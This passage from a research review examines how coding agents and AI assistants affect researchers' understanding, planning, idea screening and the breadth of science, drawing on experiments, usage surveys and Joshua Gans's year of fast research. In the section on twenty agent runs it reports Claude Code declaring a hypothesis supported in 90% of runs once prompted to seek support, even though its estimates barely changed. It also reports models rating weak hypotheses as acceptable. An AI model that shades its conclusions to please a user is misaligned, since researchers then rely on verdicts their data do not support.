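During this pause, unlike the delay in batch processing, people already had the result and could spend the five minutes working out what it meant. That may be why a short pause helped here, while Gold's participants did better with time-sharing than with batch processing. It would also fit the puzzle results, where people did worse when the information they needed was slow to arrive.

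However, each group had only about four people, and their approaches to the problem varied enormously. One spent the two hours modifying the experimenters' own program. Another distrusted computers, worked almost entirely by hand and never found a workable solution. Boehm left some of the most irregular participants out of the analysis, which could easily change the result of such a small trial. He called the study "provocative" but "hardly a predictor" of what would happen in practice, and had begun to repeat it with more people.

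Participants generally disliked waiting, even in the groups that did well. Seven and colleagues also reported evidence that some people felt pressure from the computer to respond before they were ready, and that many remembered their own problem-solving inaccurately. Researchers' enthusiasm for coding agents is therefore weak evidence that the agents are improving their thinking.

### From these delays to coding agents

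Across the puzzles, people planned more before acting when a move took more effort or they had to wait, often enough that researchers probably do something similar. The effect on quality was much less consistent. The Tower of Hanoi results and the RAND trial favour a delay, Gold's trial favours speed, and in the two block experiments of 2011 the delay made no clear difference to the number of moves.

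Agents also remove a different kind of effort from the one in these experiments. People learn nothing about the 8-puzzle by typing a string of characters, so any benefit had to come from the thinking they did to avoid typing. Writing the code for an experiment involves decisions about the research itself, so researchers who hand it to an agent could lose more than the puzzle results suggest. But weeks of coding, unlike a few seconds of typing, also take up time and attention that the researcher could have spent thinking about the question.

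Everyone in these experiments also had a fixed goal, and the experimenters could measure success in moves, hours or minutes of response time. None of the results shows whether people who act more slowly choose better questions or get better at dropping poor ones. The results support the claim that researchers will plan less before each attempt, but they provide almost no evidence for or against the claims about screens and research taste.

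An agent that takes all night to run an experiment brings back some of the old turnaround time, but not necessarily the reason to plan. When researchers could run only one job at a time, a long wait gave them a reason to choose it carefully. A researcher who can start ten versions before going home has less need to choose. A wait also doesn't guarantee that people will stop to think. Boehm noticed in 1970 that they might work on another project while they waited, "time-sharing themselves".

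Tool designers could add a pause, but the RAND trial suggests that people can also hold back without one. The group told to limit its own use ran half as many trials as the group with free access and did almost as well. But they had to keep this up for only two hours, with an observer taking notes.

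## Experiments with AI assistants: understanding and timing

In the puzzle and time-sharing experiments, people sometimes had to wait or make extra effort, but they always did the work themselves, whereas an AI assistant saves time by doing some of it for them. Researchers have recently begun to test whether people then understand the result less well, and whether it matters when in a task the AI becomes available. Only one of the main experiments used a coding agent. The others used chatbots, but people had to learn, weigh evidence or choose between ideas, which is closer to research than solving sliding-tile puzzles.

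### Building a game with or without an agent

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. It was like noughts and crosses, but players placed two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and needed a full row or column to win. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers gave this group a chatbot rather than no AI because people in experiments often use AI even when the rules forbid it. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

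The students had up to 50 minutes, and the instructions did not mention that a test would follow. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the parts quoted in each question. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features to the game, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

The students with the agent built the game faster and met more of its requirements, but they understood their code much less well (d > 0.80). Averaged over the four types of question, the students with the agent got about 67% right, compared with 84% for those who had written the code themselves.

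| Type of question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Tell your code from an equivalent version | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of your code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what a change to the code would do | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap, in recognising code, is the least worrying, because people naturally recognise code they typed an hour ago and a researcher can do without that kind of memory. It matters more that students with the agent were worse at saying what the code was for. But they were just as good at predicting what a change would do, which may be the closest of the four to what a researcher needs. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the program behaves. Scores were around 75%, so there was room for a difference to appear,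 but with 27 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

When the students had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.71). Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancelled out. They estimate that starting from a more complete game raised these students' scores by about 18 percentage points, while understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. After they adjusted for scores on the original game, the students who had used the agent did worse than those who hadn't.

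That adjustment is less reliable than the experiment. A student who built a good game by hand is probably a stronger programmer than one whose agent built an equally good game, and would be better at extending it partly for that reason. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for scores on a background quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture all the difference in skill. It is safer to conclude that the loss of understanding was real but did no overall harm on the one extension they tested. A research project involves many extensions, and a good starting version might help less with each successive one.

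It was also harder to judge students by their finished games when an agent had written the code. Students who used the chatbot built better games if they had done better on the background quiz. With the agent, nearly everyone built a good game, but students with weaker backgrounds understood theirs less. A supervisor who looks only at results could therefore miss that a student doesn't understand the experiment.

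Some ways of using the agent went with lower comprehension. Nearly all the students who had it pasted in the task's requirements at some point, and these pasted requirements made up 79% of prompts. The nine students who sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms averaged 74% on the questions, compared with 65% for those who pasted. Students who reviewed and accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, while those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. These groups are small and overlap. The careful reviewers had also done better on the background quiz, so the habits may reflect ability. Even the careful reviewers understood their code less well than the average student who had written their own.

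Students knew they understood less when they used the agent, and their ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well. They still preferred the agent, and one wrote, "I didn't have to think at all."

### Learning a new programming library

The students with the agent spent less time on their games, so the experiment can't show whether they understood less because they worked faster or because they handed over the coding. An earlier experiment helps separate these explanations. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior software engineers as they learned Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. One group had an AI assistant, while the other had only documentation and web search. Both groups completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

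InfoQ (2026) reports that the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The difference was d = 0.74, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), and was largest on debugging questions. The engineers with the assistant finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could be chance, so lack of time can't explain much of the gap in scores. Those with the assistant seem to have learned less because it did part of the work. If the same is true of research, keeping the old schedule after an agent takes over the coding would not by itself restore the lost understanding.

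How much people learned was again correlated with how they used the assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that the engineers who learned most asked follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked about concepts while writing the code themselves. Those who delegated everything worked somewhat faster but learned less. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more interested in learning.

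Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI assistance harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI after a period of study. Those who had studied with an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, assistance improved immediate performance but made people worse when they later worked alone (d of about −0.42). This harm occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Similarly, the gains in Contractor and Reyes's experiment occurred mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

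AI assistance therefore does not always prevent learning. But coding agents make the more harmful pattern of use easier, because they deliver a complete solution unless the user asks for something else. An experienced alignment researcher who delegates routine programming may lose very little. A student who has never built an experiment might lose practice in noticing what can go wrong, a skill closer to those tested by the debugging questions, where Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap.

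The age of the models also limits these results. Shen and Tamkin's assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is even older than GPT-4.1, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Newer agents make fewer mistakes and can do much more before they need help, so their users have less reason to look at the code, which could reduce understanding further. But newer agents may give better explanations to people who ask for them, and the existing experiments can't show which effect is larger.

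### Ten minutes or thirty

If people understand less when AI does the work from the start, it might help to begin alone and use AI later. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 online workers in the United States. Each participant played a city council member. A company that had contaminated the city's water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits, and participants had to write an essay explaining whether they would accept. They had seven documents, some biased or irrelevant.

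People had either 10 or 30 minutes to work on an essay. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had access to all the documents. An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, writing errors and repetition.

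| Access to the chatbot | Mean essay score, 10 minutes | Mean essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes wrote the best essays when they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did best when they started alone. Zhi and colleagues call this a reversal, and the overall pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.001 for the interaction between access and time).

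Comparisons between individual groups give weaker evidence. With 10 minutes, the groups with early or continuous access clearly outscored only the late-access group, which got the chatbot with little more than three minutes left and often made no real use of it. With 30 minutes, no difference in essay scores was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So the experiment gives only suggestive evidence that early access made the 30-minute essays worse.

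There is stronger evidence that people who started with the chatbot gained less from extra time. The extra 20 minutes added 3.9 points for people with late access and 3.0 for people with none, but only 1.2 for people with continuous access and 0.7 for people with early access. People with early access had 20 minutes without the chatbot after using it, as long as people with late access had before using it, but they apparently made less use of that time.

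Their behaviour suggests why. With 30 minutes, people without the chatbot consulted an average of 3.6 documents while writing, compared with 2.4 for people who had it throughout. The longer session also led people who started without the chatbot to add about two arguments that it had not given them, while people who started with it added almost none. Yet few participants asked it to write the essay. Most who had it from the start used it to summarise documents or check facts, which seems a sensible way to begin.

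People with continuous access also remembered less of what they had read. After the 30-minute session, they could summarise the equivalent of 2.0 of the seven documents, compared with 3.0 for people without the chatbot. As in the web game experiment, the loss was uneven, since access made no clear difference to how well people judged whether factual statements from the documents were true. In this experiment, though, people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between the groups. People may notice more easily that they don't know their own code than that they have considered fewer arguments.

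Late access did have one advantage over working alone. After 30 minutes, both groups made about the same number of valid arguments, but the late-access group better balanced arguments for and against the offer. Eight people who had argued only against it added about two arguments each in favour, on average, once they could consult the chatbot. Similarly, an alignment researcher might work out their own interpretation of a result before asking an agent for objections.

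It isn't obvious which time limit is more like research. A months-long project is more like the 30-minute session, but its last week before a conference deadline may be more like the 10-minute one. If agents lead a laboratory to expect a result in a day, its researchers may work under pressure even when the question has no deadline.

### Before or after the screen

An experiment on product design seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that teams did better when AI was available early. They asked 148 three-student teams at a Chinese university to invent products combining two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 to review their submission. Some teams had an assistant, based on the model DeepSeek V3.2, only while searching.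 Some had it only while selecting, some throughout, and some never.

Four experts then rated the proposals without knowing which teams had used AI. Teams that had the assistant during the search scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it during selection (g = 0.62, p = 0.018), although both groups had it for the same length of time and sent it about the same number of requests.

| Access to the assistant | Distinct ideas after the search | Proposals submitted | Mean creativity rating |
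|---|---|---|---|
| During the search | 19.8 | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.87 |
| During selection | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| None | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.39 |

Huang and colleagues call the path from first ideas to final proposals an idea funnel. Teams with early access to AI started with about 20 ideas and submitted about three proposals, while teams without AI started with about four ideas and submitted two. Teams with late access also started with about four, because they had no assistant until the search was over, but then added so many new ideas that they submitted the most proposals. The extra proposals brought no clear gain in quality over teams without AI (p = 0.43).

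Huang and colleagues explain the effect of timing with a mathematical model of the screen:

1. Ideas vary in quality, and ideas from AI are on average neither better nor worse than the team's own.
2. When the search ends, the team compares its ideas and keeps the best few. The more ideas it has to choose from, the better those few should be.
3. An idea that arrives later reaches the team already written out. Comparing it with the others would take time that the team needs for developing its proposals, so the team keeps the idea without checking whether it is good enough.
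4. Each extra proposal also leaves less time to develop the others.

In symbols, a team has n ideas of its own and keeps the best k. Early AI access adds a further ideas before the screen, while late access adds r ideas after it. M(n) is the average quality of the best k out of n ideas, and μ is the average quality of all ideas. Leaving aside development time, the advantage of early access is:

[M(n + a) − M(n)] + [r / (k + r)] × [M(n) − μ]

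The expression before the plus sign is the gain from choosing among more ideas. The rest is the loss from mixing unchecked ideas with checked ones.

Suppose idea quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a team keeps its best two ideas. The best two of four average 70, and the best two of 20 average about 93, so early access gains 23 points. If a team with late access adds two unchecked ideas, which average 50, to its best two of four, its average falls from 70 to 60 and the advantage of early access grows to 33 points.

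The experiment gives stronger evidence for the benefit of choosing from more ideas than for the harm from unchecked ideas. Under somewhat different assumptions, Huang and colleagues calculated that choosing from 20 ideas instead of four should raise ratings by 0.46 points, and early access raised them by 0.49 compared with no AI. But in the example above, teams with late access do worse than teams without AI, and this did not happen in the experiment. Teams with late access also abandoned most of their earlier work instead of simply adding ideas to the ones they had chosen. Only 5% of their final text matched anything from before the screen, compared with 22% for teams without AI.

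The teams' screens also showed little sign of picking out the best ideas. Proposals that dated from before the screen were rated no higher than those that came after it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that teams may have chosen poorly, or that the assistant's help with development may have made up for the ideas they discarded. If researchers are equally poor at choosing among early ideas, they will gain less from a longer list than the model predicts.

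Teams' requests to the assistant give clearer evidence about timing. The instructions for the selection stage told teams to choose among existing ideas, but teams using the assistant for the first time spent 29% of their requests on generating new ones, compared with 11% for teams that had had it from the start. Of the material from the late assistant, 9.6% entered the submission without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9% for early access, so teammates may never have discussed it.

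Some features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The organisers told teams that the number of proposals would count a little towards their score, which gave teams a reason to keep extra ones. The assistant also had instructions to suggest many ideas during the search and to refine them during selection, so the two groups differed in more than timing. The experts agreed only modestly with one another. The main result remains statistically significant under the correction Huang and colleagues planned in advance, but not under the strictest corrections.

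The result also depends on who judges the proposals and how. If each extra proposal earns a bonus of 0.1 points, late access to AI scores higher than no access. When a panel of ten language models rated the same proposals, access to AI improved the ratings, but they did not differ between early and late access. A laboratory that used AI to review its research ideas could miss a similar loss of quality.

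### Staying close to the AI's suggestions

Teams with early access had more ideas to choose from, but 18.6 of their 19.8 ideas came from the assistant, and the number that the teams wrote themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3. This raises the older worry about fixation.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that designers who used an AI image generator became more fixated than those with traditional sources of inspiration. According to *FocusGen* (2026), they also had fewer and less varied ideas. *FocusGen* also cites Doshi and Hauser, who found that language models improved individuals' creative work but made different people's ideas more alike. These results come from early tools, but they match a pattern from before AI. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes how average quality goes up and originality goes down when people in design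 contests can see the leading entries.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether thinking first reduces the AI's influence. They asked 60 online workers for ideas to support a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. People who began with GPT-4 ended up with ideas closer to its suggestions (average similarity score 0.90 versus 0.65, d = 0.75).

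Some of this difference follows from the design, since people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen. The other results are less clear than the paper's summary implies. People who started alone listed more ideas (5.6 against 3.9), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment shows that early access to AI draws people towards the AI's ideas, but it doesn't show that people's ideas become narrower or worse.

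People who began with GPT-4 also felt less ownership of the result (4.0 versus 5.0 on a seven-point scale). One participant said the AI's speed made it seem that "there is no point in putting in the thought, time, or work". That could discourage careful thinking. But designers blame ownership for their attachment to bad ideas, so a researcher who feels less ownership of an agent's proposal might find it easier to drop. Qin and colleagues did not test whether people were more willing to abandon their ideas.

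Newer tools produce working designs instead of lists of ideas, which makes them more like coding agents. In the summer of 2026, Bhat, Shah and colleagues watched 14 people redesign health apps with Figma Make, which turns written requests into interactive prototypes (*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, 2026). Participants often kept or adapted features that the tool had added without being asked. Their chat features mostly looked like ordinary chatbots, but their charts and other displays of health data varied widely. Fixation seems to have been strongest where the tool had a familiar template. However, the study had no comparison group, and people without AI might have drawn ordinary chatbots too.

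Waiting for the tool also affected how freely people tried further changes. Faster results could therefore lead someone with a vague idea to explore more.

The order in which a tool presents its work may matter as well. In *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) had 24 designers and product managers try two AI tools. One turned a request directly into a polished design. The other first laid out a range of possible designs, then made a rough version of the one the user chose. Participants said that seeing the range challenged their assumptions and revealed options they would have overlooked. Yet they preferred the polished output, partly because it was easier to show to colleagues. The tools differed in several ways, and the findings are based on users' opinions.

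### How the timing results fit together

Zhi and colleagues' 30-minute results favour starting alone, while Huang and colleagues' results favour using AI from the start, because early access was worse than no AI in the first experiment and better in the second. In both experiments, people with continuous access did about as well as people with early access, so when people first used AI seems to have mattered more than how long they had it. People with late access had main scores close to those of people without AI in both experiments.

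Huang and colleagues argue that timing should be measured relative to when people choose among their ideas, not by elapsed time. This explains why their result doesn't conflict with that of Qin and colleagues, whose experiment didn't require either group to choose among its ideas before using GPT-4. That experiment therefore tested fixation, not the effect of getting GPT-4 after making that choice. But the timing of the choice can't explain the conflict with Zhi and colleagues' result. Their participants with early access also had the chatbot before they settled on an argument, and they tended to do worse when they had 30 minutes.

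Differences between the tasks probably explain more. Everyone already knows enough about backpacks and pets to judge an idea for combining them, so a team could take 18 suggestions from an assistant and still recognise a good one. The council members had to learn about the problem from the documents, and those who relied on the chatbot's summary went back to the documents less. The scoring also differed. An essay gained points for almost every valid argument, so writers had little reason to cut any. The design teams' score was the average quality of their proposals, so dropping weak ones raised it.

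Time pressure is another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues' teams of three strangers had only 15 minutes to invent a product, so they may have been in much the same position as the people who had 10 minutes for their essays. In that case, early access might not help teams that had an hour to search. Neither experiment can test this, because Huang and colleagues kept the length of the search fixed and Zhi and colleagues did not ask people to choose among many ideas.

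Alignment research involves both types of task, so an agent could help with some of the work and harm other parts. Listing possible reasons why a model behaved oddly is like the search for product ideas, and an agent could usefully lengthen the list before anyone chooses. Reading the model's outputs to see which reason is true is more like working through the council's documents, and a researcher who starts from an agent's summary may read fewer of the outputs.

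Neither experiment involved implementation, which is what coding agents mostly speed up. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues in which AI improved design work at the ideas stage. At the implementation stage, it helped novices but slowed experts. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so the finding about experts may no longer hold.

### From one session to a research project

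All of these experiments were short, and most of the participants were students, junior engineers or online workers. The longest tasks took about an hour, whereas an alignment researcher may work on one question for a year. Nobody checked months later whether the people who had used AI understood their subject less or had worse ideas. The effect could shrink over time, because a researcher who doesn't understand an experiment on the first day may have to learn how it works when something goes wrong. It could also grow, if each new experiment builds on code and results that nobody has examined closely.

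In Huang and colleagues' design experiment, the platform ended the search for ideas after 15 minutes and told teams to choose their best ones. Many research projects have no set point for making that choice. A researcher with a coding agent can keep generating and testing ideas indefinitely, and each may come with code and a graph. Teams in the experiment that wanted to compare a late idea with the others had to take time away from developing their proposals. With an agent, development takes much less of the researcher's time, which should leave more for comparison. But a new experiment also takes little effort to add, so the researcher may keep it in the paper without asking whether it belongs there.

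Balepur and colleagues' experiment is the closest to instant implementation, but it gave students the game's design and a list of requirements, so they didn't have to frame a question or drop an idea. A closer test would let researchers choose their own questions, randomly assign some of them to use agents for several months, and have experts judge both the questions and the results. The researchers would also need to explain their findings and predict what would happen under new conditions, since that was the only part of the comprehension test where students with an agent did as well as the others.

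## Surveys, usage records and first-hand reports from researchers

Nobody has yet run a months-long trial of agents with working researchers, so evidence about real projects comes from records of what scientists ask AI to do, large collections of their papers, and their own accounts. These sources cover work that took weeks or years, but hardly any measure how quickly a scientist got from an idea to a result.

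### What scientists ask AI to do

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave a group of academic scientists free access to its tools. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million research messages from 1,819 of these scientists. All three authors have positions at OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor, so they have an interest in the results.

More than half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading or writing. According to OpenAI's summary of *Science at the Frontier*, 68% of the scientists also used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. That figure includes anyone who sent at least three such messages, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) summarizes the same data and reports that only about 7% of ChatGPT requests concerned ideas and hypotheses.

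AI influenced the choice of questions mostly while scientists were still exploring a direction, when they often asked it to propose something to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Zhidongxi reports that in 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked for improvements to an existing idea, in 35% they gave the AI a specific problem to work on, and in 23% they asked it for research questions. The scientist therefore brought the question in about seven cases out of ten. This is mildly reassuring, although some of those questions may have come from an earlier conversation with the AI.

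On average, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for research software. Within the same type of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, which suggests they saved their attention for the harder cases. But the rate doesn't show how carefully they checked the output, because it leaves out mistakes they fixed by hand, such as an error in a graph, and includes minor requests, such as asking for a shorter paragraph.

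Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that without AI, writing research software would take 2.83 times as long and developing ideas about twice as long. The most common complaint, from 45.4%, was the time it took to check and correct the AI's work. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, Xu (2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the estimates because people are poor judges of their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. Other critics noted that software sorted the messages and that, for privacy, nobody read them to check the categories. Liao acknowledged that the effect on ideas is still an open question, including how many of the AI's suggestions end up in published papers.

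A Google survey of over 600 scientists, reported by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science*, is more relevant to the worry about lost screens. On average, the scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and "a tilt toward safer questions". A backlog isn't necessarily bad, because it can create a screen. A laboratory with 30 hypotheses that can run only five physical experiments has to choose among them. An alignment team whose experiments run entirely on computers could have agents test all 30 without choosing.

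The tilt towards safer questions is more troubling, but the evidence for it comes from scientists' impressions of their own work. Most of the usage data also comes from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published in the same month as OpenAI's study, covered 207,000 research sessions. Outsiders have no comparable records to check such figures against.

### Which AI ideas scientists would pursue

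In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They invited the preprints' authors to rate five hypotheses each on how novel, feasible and probable they were, and on how willing the authors would be to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

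Models that reason before they answer produced hypotheses as varied as the scientists' own, while older chat models kept proposing similar ones. But all the models rarely suggested that an expected effect would be absent. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had suggested this, none of the models did. An alignment researcher who relies on AI for hypotheses might therefore see too few that predict a proposed safety method will have no effect.

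The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended much more on how probable it seemed than on how novel it was (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12), and they preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. A field could therefore narrow even if AI offered a wide range of ideas.

This caution was greatest in biology and medicine, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments there. If they are right, instant implementation should make researchers bolder, because testing an unlikely idea would take only an afternoon. The scientists in Google's survey reported the opposite, but many still had to wait for physical experiments.

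The study also gives a reason not to leave the screening to AI. When language models rated the same hypotheses, the correlation between their scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models rated almost everything as acceptable. The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' own. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, which are now old, so current models may do better.

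Bao and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in about 39 million papers on medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, abstracts that reported no null results (findings of no effect or no difference) became more common, reversing an earlier decline. The centre of each field also moved faster. In medicine, the range of topics widened briefly and then narrowed.

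Bao and colleagues call this analysis descriptive, and it can't show that ChatGPT caused the changes. Medicine was also coming out of a pandemic, which had drawn many researchers to one subject. Faster implementation is an even less likely cause, because most of the papers from after 2022 appeared before coding agents could do much of the implementation. It's also unclear whether the findings apply to alignment research, since the survey left out arXiv, where much of the field posts its papers.

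### Narrowing that began before agents

The best-known evidence of narrowing is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It reports two figures that are easy to misread: AI shrinks the range of topics by 4.63% and reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22%.

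The 4.63% is a comparison between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and does not measure how much science has narrowed over time. Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where similar papers lie close together. They then drew a batch of papers, found its centre, and measured the distance to the paper farthest away:

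knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, and c is the average position of the batch. The median distance from c to the farthest paper was 4.63% shorter for batches of AI papers than for batches without AI.

The 22% refers to citations. Papers that cited the same AI paper were less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a "lonely crowd" gathered around popular topics, but the finding doesn't show that scientists talked to one another less.

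Most of this evidence concerns older tools. Support vector machines and convolutional neural networks were among the most common AI methods in the papers, and researchers often had to collect large datasets and write their own code to use them. Data availability was a major influence on which topics attracted AI, while a topic's existing impact or funding made hardly any difference. Narrowing therefore accompanied AI even when implementation was slow, which suggests that it has causes other than speed. Agents might still add to the narrowing if researchers favour questions that an agent can test immediately, as the LessWrong researcher did.

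Hao and colleagues also found that teams on AI papers included an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other papers, so fewer junior scientists may have been learning research taste from experienced colleagues on each project. But junior scientists who used AI went on to lead projects 1.37 years sooner. Both results are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

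Testing whether speed narrows research would require comparing otherwise similar laboratories that differ in how quickly they can implement ideas. The OpenAI study, the survey of hypotheses and the *Nature* paper do not include such a comparison.

### Twenty runs of the same project

If agents always chose the same method, faster research would quickly become more uniform. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied using identical data. Each agent completed the whole project 20 times, from research design to written conclusion, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. The researchers mainly compared these runs with the work of 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

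Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did. Claude Code tried more, averaging 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. No model from either agent exactly matched one from a human team, but the estimates were mostly similar. For all three groups, the most common result was an effect that the data could not distinguish from zero.

There were some signs of uniformity. Codex used the same standard form of regression in 95% of its runs, and both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several policy questions into one scale. Researchers also see the variety only if they run an agent several times. A single run produces one analysis, which may look like the obvious way to answer the question. Twenty runs would show how much the answer depends on the method, and would take much less human work than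 recruiting 20 teams.

The agents were less reliable when they drew conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told them to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. A researcher attached to an idea could therefore get a favourable conclusion from an analysis that hardly supports it. A milder prompt, which gave the agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration, changed their methods but not their verdicts. Among the human teams, researchers' prior views were associated with their conclusions.

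This is good evidence against the idea that coding agents inevitably make research methods uniform. It doesn't show whether people who use them choose a narrower range of questions, because everyone in the comparison received the same question and data. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports less encouraging results on the choice of ideas. It scored potential impact by how often other scientists cited similar papers, and AI-generated ideas scored 21.3% lower than human papers that built on the same earlier work. But this score is a crude guide, because when the researchers used it to predict how often human papers would be cited, the correlation was only 0.155.

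### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

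This gap could mean that programmers produce a lot of code that nobody needs. But it would also appear if they were trying several versions and screening out the bad ones, or waiting for colleagues to review the code. For research, it would help to know why people abandoned attempts that never became papers.

### Joshua Gans's year of fast research

The economist Joshua Gans reports that he used o1-pro, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, to turn a fairly light-hearted idea into a paper in less than an hour, and that *Economics Letters* published it. He then spent 2025 testing what would happen if he did all his research that way. He worked down a list of ideas he had never developed, added new ones as they occurred to him, and tried to finish each paper as quickly as possible.

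His rule was to release a paper only when he felt "satisfied" with it. He cut out discussion and comments from colleagues while he worked, then sent the papers to journals for validation. He discarded many others because he thought they couldn't or shouldn't be published.

Gans wrote a lot of working papers during the year. Journals below the top tier accepted a few, some better journals asked for revisions, and top journals rejected several. Gans concluded that he had turned too many weak ideas into papers, including ones on waiting at the airport, leaving a theatre, Catch-22 situations and whether people could manipulate AI reviewers. He thinks these ideas were fine but not very significant, which he didn't realise until referees told him. The problems had been "reasonably hard to do", he says, "and I was happy to have solved them".

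Gans blames a lack of decision points. In the past, when a project became difficult, he had to ask whether it was worth continuing, and he dropped some of the weaker ones. AI removed many of the difficulties, so he asked less often. His experience matches the worry that instant implementation removes the screens on weak ideas, and it fits the model in which effort filters ideas. In that model, though, the extra weak ideas don't harm the good ones. Gans found that weak ideas also got into his better papers, because AI made it so easy to add sections. He now calls these sections "bloat" and suspects that they may have distracted readers from the main idea.

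Speed also affected how well Gans understood his own results. He checked the mathematics carefully, but some papers had subtler faults in their use of equilibrium concepts or their assumptions about what people knew. Usually only one referee noticed the fault. Gans repaired each of these papers while keeping the basic idea, but at other times he had spent days believing he had a result when he didn't. He used to simplify a model until he could explain its result intuitively, going back and forth between the intuition and the mathematics. With AI, he was tempted to produce more general results that he couldn't check this way.

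He called the experiment "a failure". It aimed to do research at high speed with little human input, and he doubts that better models would have made it succeed. He thinks research still needs the judgement that comes from experience, the opinions of colleagues, and time for ideas to develop.

Even so, Gans still uses AI first. It helped him understand a dense economics paper by Carnehl and Schneider, and he then wrote several papers building on theirs. He considers these among his better ideas, and they were in his own speciality, the economics of AI. He plans to keep the tools but add seminars, more checks on whether a project is worth doing, and a pause before he releases anything.

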